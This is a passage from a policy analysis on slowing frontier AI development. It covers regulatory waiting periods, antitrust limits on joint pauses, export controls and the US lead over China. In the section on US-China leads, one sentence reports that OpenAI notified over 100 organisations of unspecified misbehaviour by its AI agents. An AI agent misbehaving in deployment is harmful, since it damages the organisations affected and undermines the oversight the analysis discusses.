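A company can therefore refuse to pause alone and still ask for a law that would make it pause. It can't oppose such a law by citing the danger from careless domestic rivals, though it may still cite the danger from foreign ones.

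### When the delay is unequal

The length of the delay matters less to the leader than whether its rivals suffer the same one. If the leader is *L* months ahead, and a rule costs it *d₁* months and its closest rival *d₂*, its new lead is

L − (d₁ − d₂)

A developer with a two-month lead would still be a month ahead under a rule that delayed it by 12 months and its rival by 11, but it would fall a month behind under a rule that delayed it by three months and didn't delay its rival.

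The same rule can hurt some developers more than others. A six-month ban on releasing new models would do the most harm to companies that depend on selling them. OpenAI was already losing more than it earned in the third quarter of 2026, whereas Google and Meta could keep buying chips with their advertising income.

Thresholds can leave some developers out. California's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places its main duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. The European Union presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations pose systemic risk. But computing power is a poor guide to capability. By Epoch AI's estimates, Moonshot came within two points of GPT-5 using 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below both thresholds. Epoch's speculative estimate for GPT-5 is also below California's threshold. An American start-up that learned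 from the leaders' results could get close to the frontier while staying below both thresholds. A revenue test would cover OpenAI but not a well-funded start-up with nothing on sale.

Officials can also enforce a general rule selectively. When the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models in June 2026, OpenAI kept selling a model that Anthropic said had the same weakness. A government that dislikes one developer could use a general power to block models against that developer alone. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed limiting the power to four dangers (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research) and adding safeguards against political favouritism. Lifland expects disputed judgement calls even with these limits, because the science of assessing these risks is immature. But he would rather give the government this power than trust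 companies to weigh the risks of their own work.

Some work might move abroad, especially if the law covered only data centres on American soil. Developers would find it harder to escape a law that applied to American companies wherever they trained, or that made compliance a condition of selling in the United States. Moving would also take time, because developers have made multi-year commitments to particular sites.

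A rule that covers only releases has a larger gap, because it doesn't apply to models that companies use internally. A company could train a model, use it for research for months, and ask for permission only when it wanted to sell it. Developers would all lose sales, but the technical race would continue at nearly full speed, and customers and outside testers would see less of it. In June, Amodei proposed giving the government the power to block deployment, and by November also wanted it to be able to block training and internal use.

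### Which rules slow anyone down?

Most rules in force by December 2026 required companies to disclose what they do and manage their risks. The proposals in Congress would go further.

| Rule | What it asks for | Could it slow a developer? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A published safety framework that the company must follow, and incident reports | Only by holding a company to its own promises | In force since January 2026 |
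| New York's RAISE Act | Similar disclosure | As in California | Signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Risk management and incident reports for the most capable models | Yes, by restricting or withdrawing a model in Europe | In force; enforceable against these models since August 2026 |
| White House accord | Internal controls, outside audits and board oversight | No | Voluntary; first deadlines on 31 December |
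| US testing framework | Government access to top models before release | Yes, in practice, by delaying releases | Voluntary on paper |
| FRONTIER Act | Evaluations by independent organisations, with no binding federal safety standards | Yes, if the government blocks a model | Revised House bill, not law |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before release | Yes | Senate bill, not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies, safety standards and possible limits on growth | Yes, including research | Discussion draft |

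Amodei describes the California and New York laws and Illinois's SB 315 as transparency laws. Anthropic supported all three because it thought the risks were still too unclear for precise rules and that disclosure would supply the evidence for better ones. By June 2026 Amodei thought the risks were clear enough for binding regulation, modelled on aviation regulation, that would have outside testers examine every model above a threshold of computing power.

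Requiring a company to follow its own framework can slow it down if it has promised to stop at some point, but the requirement also gives it a reason to promise less. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment less than two months after California's law took effect, though it cited competition.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, covers all five leading American developers and the chipmaker Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. Under the accord, each company should have internal controls on its models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that receives reports from all of them (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord raises the possibility of turning these measures into law, but it creates no new legal requirements.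 Trump called it morally binding. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported that each company later committed to form its monitoring team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards were due by 31 January 2027, and the companies would aim to hold a first board committee review by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing. The accord might make careless developers a little more careful, and because all five leaders signed it, none of them should lose ground by complying. But it doesn't require anyone to slow down, whatever the auditors find.

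The testing framework has a stronger effect than its wording suggests. An executive order in June 2026 called for voluntary arrangements that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. That same month, the government forced Anthropic's withdrawal and asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result licensing in practice. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Without published terms, outsiders can't check whether officials treat developers alike, and a developer can't be sure its rivals face the same delay.

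*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three proposals in Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would in effect write the administration's current approach into law by requiring approval before each release. Only the SAFE AI Act directly addresses the pace of development. It would have government evaluators test models before both internal use and release, and it would let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow or how much they put into developing them. CAISI could also require "meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research.

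However, most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start only after 18 months. If the length of task that models can complete kept doubling every 3.6 months, the rate METR measured in November, it would grow 32-fold in that time. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but these orders apply to one case at a time and are the easiest kind of power to use selectively.

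None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, which is a recent change. The first version of the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, aimed to set uniform national standards and avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A Senate draft in September would have created a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models, but it would also have overridden state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the July bill, had not formally joined the revised version by early December. The SAFE AI Act had one Republican backer.

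### A legal waiting period

In the November essay, Amodei lists five elements for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. The speed limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which companies could not use a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to make future models more capable. A qualified agency could lengthen the period substantially. Anthropic's 14-day experiment is a shorter, voluntary version of this waiting period.

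Lifland reports that the AI Futures Project's model predicts a median delay of about two months to the full automation of AI research, the point at which AI matches the best human researchers. The predicted delay to the automation of nearly all white-collar work is about three and a half to five months. Both estimates are very uncertain, and they assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to an AI model, which Lifland calls generous. No bill that could achieve this was close to passing in December. Gould and Bostock, using the same group's model, found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days.

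Longer waits bring diminishing returns in those results. A 14-day wait produces 37 days of delay, or 2.6 days per day waited, while a 60-day wait produces 2.1 days per day waited.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of Claude follow once recursive self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, and six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months. So even if companies did no research while they waited, the proposed law would barely provide the extra year or two that Amodei said in September could greatly reduce the risk.

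The law would have to define which models must wait, and a poor definition could give a rival the lead. Suppose the waiting period is 60 days and a competitor matches the leader's model 47 days after the leader finishes it, the shortest recent interval on Epoch's index. The table counts days from when the leader finishes.

| Who has to wait | Leader may use its model for research | Rival may use its model for research |
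|---|---|---|
| Each company, after finishing its own new model | Day 60 | Day 107 |
| Only a company whose model advances the frontier | Day 60 | Day 47 |
| Everyone, until 60 days after the first model of that level | Day 60 | Day 60 |

The first design preserves the leader's advantage. The second puts the rival 13 days ahead in AI-assisted research, because a model that matches the frontier doesn't have to wait. Anthropic's voluntary rule, which applies to models that advance the frontier, is worded this way. The third removes the research advantage of finishing first, so it would also weaken the incentive to race. Under all three, a company could try to avoid waiting by improving its models in steps too small to count as significant.

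Lifland likes waiting periods but wants longer ones, and would rather cap the computing power companies use for AI research than block models that cross a danger threshold without enough safeguards. A regulator can count chips and hours without first deciding how dangerous a model is. A company under a cap could use its spare chips to serve customers, so the cap would cost it less than a halt. The SAFE AI Act's wording on limits to "inputs" seems broad enough to allow such a cap.

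A cap on research computing can also affect companies unequally. Cutting every company's research computing by half would probably leave them in roughly the same order, but holding them all to the same fixed amount would take the most from Google and the least from Anthropic, going by FutureSearch's ranking of their computing power. Inspectors would also have to distinguish computing used for research from computing used to serve customers, which is difficult when a company's own researchers are among the heaviest users of its models.

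### Could companies agree among themselves?

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter asking for the means to slow down together. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported that the signatories worked at companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The letter eventually listed 1,171 names, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan and John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines.

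The signatories argue that society may need more time as AI research becomes automated, but that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for a deliberate slowdown. They don't ask anyone to slow down yet, which probably made the letter easier to sign. The letter shows that many people inside these companies see the same collective action problem that Anthropic describes and want outside help solving it. Schulman added that companies should start designing these tools before the government gets involved.

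US competition law may prevent companies from going much further. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the Sherman Act bans agreements in restraint of trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms, but they condemn some kinds of agreement regardless of the reasons for them. A classic example is an agreement among competitors to limit output. A joint pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

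The risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. Felstead discusses versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which other companies also pause when one company's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities.

| Arrangement | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, since there is no agreement |
| Each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, whose tests trigger pauses | Easier to defend, but one company's failed test still limits another's output |
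| Companies sign a joint agreement to pause | High; a court might condemn it outright |
| A law requires all of them to stop | Largely gone, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

Verification, duties to notify one another and penalties for cheating would make a joint pause more reliable, but they would also be the best proof of an illegal agreement. The partial pauses by OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 raise little legal concern if each company decided alone. Pachocki's suggestion that developers agree on common limits would be riskier without a law behind it. Irving's proposal, in which one company stops and resumes if nobody follows, looks safer as long as the others also decide for themselves.

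Safety might not be an adequate defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic AI risks. Even so, a company would face years of litigation and triple damages, and state attorneys general could sue even if Washington promised leniency. Its lawyers could reasonably advise against joining a pause that a court might eventually have allowed.

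The government could help without passing a law. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into their guidance on collaboration among competitors, and Felstead suggests that the agencies could use new guidelines to explain when they would weigh a pause on its merits. That would reduce the risk of federal action but not of private lawsuits. A statute would solve the problem more cleanly, and it could also give inspectors a legal right to enter a company and impose penalties that a voluntary group can't.

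### Do large developers gain from regulation?

A common objection is that big AI companies want rules because smaller competitors can't afford to follow them. In September Amodei acknowledged that people accuse Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning that it shapes the rules for its own benefit, because it supports regulation. Large companies can afford compliance more easily. Anthropic could have covered a hypothetical $50 million annual compliance bill with about seven hours' revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A start-up with $20 million in annual sales would need outside money to pay it.

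Legislators can respond by exempting small developers. The July version of the FRONTIER Act set duties according to a developer's size, and its co-sponsor Scott Franklin said it covered only "the handful of companies" building the most advanced models. Amodei also takes two positions that a company mainly seeking protection would oppose. In passages quoted by Mowshowitz, he argues that a federal law should set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and that complying with it should not shield a company from lawsuits. The Center for AI Safety accuses Anthropic of lobbying to weaken safety bills, which would also be hard to reconcile with using strict rules to keep competitors out.

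A rule that slows everyone equally keeps them in the same order, so the company in front when it takes effect stays there for longer. Exemptions don't answer this version of the objection. Followers have good reason to suspect a leader that proposes such a rule. That reason was weaker in late 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI were so close that neither had much of a lead to protect. A waiting period that ends for everyone on the same day would weaken it further, because the leader would give up its head start in research.

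Exempting small developers also gives them a chance to overtake the leaders, which a uniform rule should prevent, but how much this matters depends on how far behind they are. In August the strongest American developer outside the top five, Thinking Machines, would have needed about 11 months to reach the frontier. A law that bound only the five leaders could therefore have delayed them by almost that long before an exempt American company took the lead, if that company had kept its usual pace. Lifland expects Amodei's waiting period to cause a delay of two to five months, which is well within that margin. A one-year delay would be too long, especially if researchers and investors moved to the exempt company because it could go faster.

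## Would rules on US developers give the lead to China?

Congress can bind American developers but not Chinese ones. If a US law delayed American developers by more months than they are ahead, a Chinese company would take the lead, and Anthropic's argument against pausing on its own would apply to the whole country.

According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei argued in September that AI companies in democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. On this view, the US has a limited number of months to devote to safety.

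### How many months can the US spend?

Estimates of the US lead over China range from about four to nine months. Epoch AI puts the lag of open-weight models in early 2026 at four months, and the average Chinese lag since 2023 is seven months. Ahmed reported in November that the lag might grow to nine months. McGuire, at the Council on Foreign Relations, puts it at six to eight.

The delay a law would cause is just as uncertain. Lifland expects a 60-to-90-day waiting period to add roughly two months to the time before AI fully automates AI research. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

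Suppose a rule stops all American progress for *d* months, the US starts *L* months ahead, and Chinese developers move at a fraction *f* of their usual pace. Then

lead left = L − f × d

The table gives the lead left in months. A minus sign means that China is ahead.

| US lead | Length of stop | China 30% slower | China at its usual pace | China 30% faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 months | 2.6 | 2 | 1.4 |
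| 4 months | 6 months | −0.2 | −2 | −3.8 |
| 4 months | 12 months | −4.4 | −8 | −11.6 |
| 7 months | 2 months | 5.6 | 5 | 4.4 |
| 7 months | 6 months | 2.8 | 1 | −0.8 |
| 7 months | 12 months | −1.4 | −5 | −8.6 |
| 9 months | 2 months | 7.6 | 7 | 6.4 |
| 9 months | 6 months | 4.8 | 3 | 1.2 |
| 9 months | 12 months | 0.6 | −3 | −6.6 |

Chinese developers might slow down because they would have less to copy. If half their progress comes from learning from leading American developers, in the earlier model they would take ten months instead of seven to catch up, a pace about 30% slower. But they might speed up if Beijing saw an opening and gave its best developers more chips and money.

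The US stays ahead in every case after a two-month stop, but loses its lead in all but one after a 12-month stop. The dispute is mainly about rules that would delay US developers by around six months. With a delay that long, the US would lose a four-month lead even if China slowed down, but would keep a nine-month lead even if China sped up.

A rule may delay developers by less than its nominal length if it prevents accidents. Parrack points out that forced pauses, failed training runs and a cancelled release had already set OpenAI back weeks to months by October, and that the company had notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. If a rule imposed a two-month delay but prevented one month of such setbacks, it would shorten the lead by only one month.

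On the other hand, two six-month stops would use up as much of the lead as one 12-month stop, unless American developers rebuilt it in between. They might, since the gap on Epoch's index tripled between January and November 2025, though nobody was trying to slow them down during that period.

### Slowing down without stopping

Parrack thinks the US can slow down and still stay ahead of China because its main advantage is computing power, where it leads by about nine to one. Parrack proposes limiting the computing power that companies use for research while letting them continue to sell their models.

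Parrack estimates that one leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. On these figures, research speed rises roughly with the square root of computing power. If a law halved the American company's research computing, the company would still have 1.75 times as much as the Chinese one and work about 1.3 times as fast. It would become the slower of the two only if its computing power fell by more than 70%.

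If American companies worked 1.9 times as fast, though, their lead should have been growing steadily, and it hasn't. Copying could explain why, in which case Chinese developers would be getting almost half of their progress from American work. If this help shrinks in proportion to the gap, as in the earlier model, halving American research computing would reduce the gap in capability to a little over a third of its present size, where it would settle. The US would stay ahead, but a later setback could easily erase its lead. Or the 1.9 estimate may be too high because Chinese developers make up for some of their missing chips with better methods.

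Parrack also argues that losing the lead in model quality would not be a disaster, since the US could run about nine times as much AI as China. If China put half its computing power into research and the US matched that amount, the US would have 17 times as much left for everything else:

(9 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 17

Bauschard questions the link between AI and national power. Drones need minerals, components, factories and trained crews as well as software, so a country that moved ahead on a capability index could not immediately dominate others. That weakens Amodei's claim about what China would gain from a lead. It also weakens Parrack's reassurance, because millions of extra AI workers can't make up for missing factories.

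### Chips and money

Chips probably limit Chinese developers more than money does, since the developers can't legally buy Nvidia's best chips at any price. Huawei, China's leading chip designer, makes weaker chips than Nvidia and fewer of them. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) multiply these two differences and estimate that Huawei will produce about 25 times less computing power than Nvidia. They expect Huawei to improve a lot by 2030 but think export controls will keep it from catching up by then.

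Chinese chips have nevertheless taken much of the home market. AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026) gives figures from the research firm IDC for AI chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026.

| Supplier | Chips shipped | Share | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 678,000 | 34% | Down 44% |
| Huawei | 572,000 | 28% | Up 86% |
| All suppliers | 2,008,000 | 100% | – |

These figures count chips, so they overstate how much of the computing power is Chinese. They also don't show what the chips are used for. In *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, Li (2026) found that developers still rely on Nvidia for the most demanding work. But there are exceptions. The food-delivery company Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips, according to Gul, and within weeks the model was among the three most used on OpenRouter,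 a marketplace for AI models.

China's industry ministry aims for 9,800 exaflops of AI computing by 2030 (one exaflop is a billion billion operations a second), with $532 billion of planned investment over five years (Hart 2026, *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*). By comparison, Anthropic alone has commitments of almost $900 billion, though some are conditional. Hart also reports that DeepSeek plans to install 160,000 Huawei chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. That is more than a quarter of what Huawei shipped in China in half a year, so even one large project takes up much of the domestic supply.

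### Export controls and smuggling

For years, US rules restricted shipments of advanced chips to China but let Chinese companies rent the same chips in other countries. Smugglers also evaded the controls. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the White House says Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand. McGuire concludes that China is becoming more reliant on American technology, and notes that K3 is so large it has to run on advanced chips, almost all of which are American.

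On 19 November, the US government began restricting Chinese companies' access to rented computing, under a rule announced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Data centres now need a licence to use advanced chips to provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Exporters also need licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies there.

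Enforcement had been weak. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, was under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes reports that the Commerce Department had delayed sanctioning it for months. The department sanctioned Megaspeed and six other companies in Southeast Asia on 23 November. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive that month but returned less than two weeks later, according to NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026). In December, he told the Senate that Nvidia had complied with export controls but accepted that people were smuggling computers containing its chips, according to Newsweek and PBS News.

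Rhodium estimated how many times more computing power the US would have than Chinese firms under two policies. Under the looser one, Chinese firms rent chips through American cloud companies. Under the stricter one, the US enforces its controls on renting and smuggling and withdraws licences to sell China the H200, an older Nvidia chip.

| US policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows fast |
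|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Stricter | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is a muddle between the two, partly because Washington fears Chinese retaliation. The difference between the two could affect the US lead as much as many safety rules would. Strict enforcement would double the gap in computing power in 2027 from six times to 12, in effect halving China's computing power. By the square-root rule, that would slow Chinese research by about 30%, enough for a seven-month US lead to survive a ten-month stop.

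Huang argues that tighter controls would instead push China to become self-reliant sooner. Hart's report that Chinese buyers avoid American chips even when licences exist fits that view, but Beijing has its own reasons for wanting self-reliance and might pursue it whatever Washington did. The table partly supports Huang because fast growth in Chinese production would, by 2030, remove most of the gain from strict controls. But if the slowdown came in 2027, the stricter policy would help the US keep its lead under either assumption about growth in Chinese production.

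### Many developers with few chips each

China has dozens of companies making competitive models. Gul lists ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Xiaomi alongside the better-known DeepSeek and Moonshot, and argues that China can stay near the frontier even if one or two fail. These companies also use their chips efficiently. Moonshot, for example, nearly matched GPT-5, probably with far less computing power.

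Having many developers spreads scarce chips thinly. Parrack considers whether China could pool its computing power in one project while American companies stayed separate. If the US had nine times as much computing power as China, such a project would have more than any American company with less than a ninth of the US total. Pooling might therefore eliminate an individual American company's advantage without changing the national ratio. But China would lose some of the variety that Gul admires, and rival companies might not cooperate well. An American slowdown could make Beijing more willing to try pooling, which is the most plausible way for China to speed up in response.

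### What binds Chinese developers at home

Chinese developers also face rules. Since August 2023, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* have required companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before they offer the public a service that could influence opinion. Much of the review concerns banned content. The measures exempt organisations that develop models without offering them to the public in mainland China, so registration can delay a launch without delaying training or internal use.

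On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

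Neither set of rules limits how fast a company can develop AI in China. If the export controls led companies to publish less, outsiders would learn less about Chinese methods and might find the race harder to judge. Chinese developers could lose foreign customers because of the controls, but the controls could also help them keep any lead they gained.

### Would China agree to slow down too?

Chinese leaders have said they worry about an uncontrolled race. Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that it is unsafe to accelerate without working brakes. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, two of China's best-known computer scientists, went further when they signed the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* with other Chinese and Western researchers in Beijing in 2024. The statement says that no AI system should be able to improve itself without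 explicit human approval and help.

Neither statement committed China to anything, and Beijing did not take up Amodei's proposal in September 2026. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) notes that Washington did not take it up either, although the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind all backed it. But AI risk topped the agenda for a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping that month, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to discuss pacing, define the most urgent safety concerns and share research. During Xi's visit, the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which could help build trust but does not slow any developer down.

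Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), a detailed Chinese response to the idea of a pause, is sceptical. It points out that Anthropic called for a coordinated slowdown three days after filing to sell shares, and that a pause would protect companies already in front. It also objects that companies can train models in secret, that no independent body exists to check them, and that models would go through several generations while governments negotiated. The analysis dates from June, before the summer's break-ins gave other companies reasons to slow down, so its suspicion about Anthropic's motives is now less convincing than its doubts about verification.

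Fairness may be as hard to agree on as verification. If both countries froze their progress, the US would keep its lead for as long as the freeze lasted. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the US should be ready to threaten China with "throttling" and to give up that threat in exchange for a slowdown by both countries. The threat might persuade China to negotiate, but it could also convince Beijing that the US wanted to hold it back rather than make AI safer.

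Bauschard describes a more dangerous version of the same problem, in which a large American lead might make China fear that it is running out of time to act. A 2025 report by FP Analytics warned that Beijing might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it thought US companies were close to human-level AI. An American slowdown might reduce that fear, as long as China could see it happening.

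### What each side assumes

Amodei would slow down only as far as the US lead allows, and would try to extend that lead with export controls. Amodei also wants to coordinate with China on safety but rejects a full pause. According to a passage that Bauschard quotes, a Chinese lead would put the Chinese Communist Party's projects "in a position to militarily dominate democracies". The developers on those projects would also take alignment risks that American companies are trying to avoid.

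The pause Amodei wants under this plan is longer than the US lead. A lead of *L* months lasts through a stop of *d* months only if China slows to *L* ÷ *d* of its usual pace. With a seven-month lead, China would have to slow to 58% of its usual pace for the US to stop for a year, and to 29% for two years. Strict export controls might slow China to about 70%, and having less to copy might slow it to 70% of that. If the two effects multiplied, China would move at about half its usual pace and the lead would last 14 months. The low end of Amodei's range is therefore achievable on favourable assumptions, but the high end would need an agreement or a much larger lead.

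The AI Futures Project, Lifland's group, thinks that making superintelligent AI safe will take many years of slowdown. A seven-month US lead would allow five years only if China slowed to 12% of its usual pace, which no export control is likely to achieve. The group therefore wants the US to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the US is serious, and then to negotiate an international slowdown. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the US would resume research as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

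Pausing before a deal would shrink the lead that the US might want to use in bargaining. But if Salib and Goldstein are right that China won't accept second place, a smaller gap could make a deal easier to reach. The group's plan depends on noticing early that talks are failing. If the US had a seven-month lead and China kept its usual pace, the US would have to decide within seven months.

Others oppose any delay, some because they doubt the danger. Huang, who dissented from the September calls for pacing, sees recursive self-improvement as another normal step in AI development. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, accuses Anthropic of using warnings about risk to protect its own position, according to the Fudan analysis. The argument that delay itself is dangerous depends on a different premise, that the first country to fully automate AI research would gain a decisive advantage.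 If that is true, losing even a few weeks could matter enormously when the lead is short.

Rhodium treats that premise as the fundamental question in the debate over export controls. Anthropic and many supporters of tight controls accept it, while Huang doesn't. If self-improvement speeds up progress only gradually, a country that arrives three months late loses some business and influence but can still catch up. If it gives the winner a decisive advantage, coming second is much worse, but so is winning with a model that nobody can control. Anyone who opposes all delay on these grounds also has to assume that safety work needs almost no extra time.

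| Position | The US lead | Time that safety needs | Chinese intentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Months, which export controls can extend | An extra year or two would help greatly | Hostile if China leads, but some cooperation is possible |
| Parrack | Months in models, years in computing power | Enough to justify pacing | China will copy or steal what it can |
| AI Futures Project | Far too short | Many years | China might agree if the US shows it is serious |
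| Opponents of any delay on security grounds | Too short to give up any of it | Little or none | China will race whatever the US does |

The last column is the least certain, because nobody can know whether China would match an American slowdown until the US offers one that China could verify. By contrast, analysts can estimate the lead from test scores, and researchers will learn more about how long safety work takes as they do it.

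### Has regulation moved the lead before?

No safety law has clearly moved AI leadership from one country to another. This is weak evidence that such laws are harmless, because no leading country has yet had a law that slowed its developers by months.

In August 2023, China began requiring AI companies to register before a public launch. The US had no similar federal requirement at the time. Chinese companies nearly closed the gap with the US on Epoch's index by January 2025, so the rule evidently did not stop them from catching up. But a rule that applied to research could have had a very different effect.

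Europe is a poor example of regulation causing a region to lose its lead in AI. American companies were already ahead when the EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, although the law may have made it harder for Europe to catch up.

Export controls are the most serious attempt so far to use regulation to change the gap between countries. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) reports that some experts thought the US was three years or more ahead when it introduced the controls in October 2022. By July 2026, just after K3 came out, the lead seemed to Chow to have shrunk to weeks, though later tests suggested months. The lead shrank while the controls were in force, but it might have shrunk faster without them, and smuggling and renting meant they never fully applied.

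The US government's restrictions in June 2026, which kept Anthropic's best models off the market until 1 July, come closest to a test of slowing the leading developer. Moonshot announced K3 about two weeks later, but it must have done most of the work on K3 before the restrictions began, so they can hardly explain how close K3 came. K3 was still behind Anthropic's restored model.
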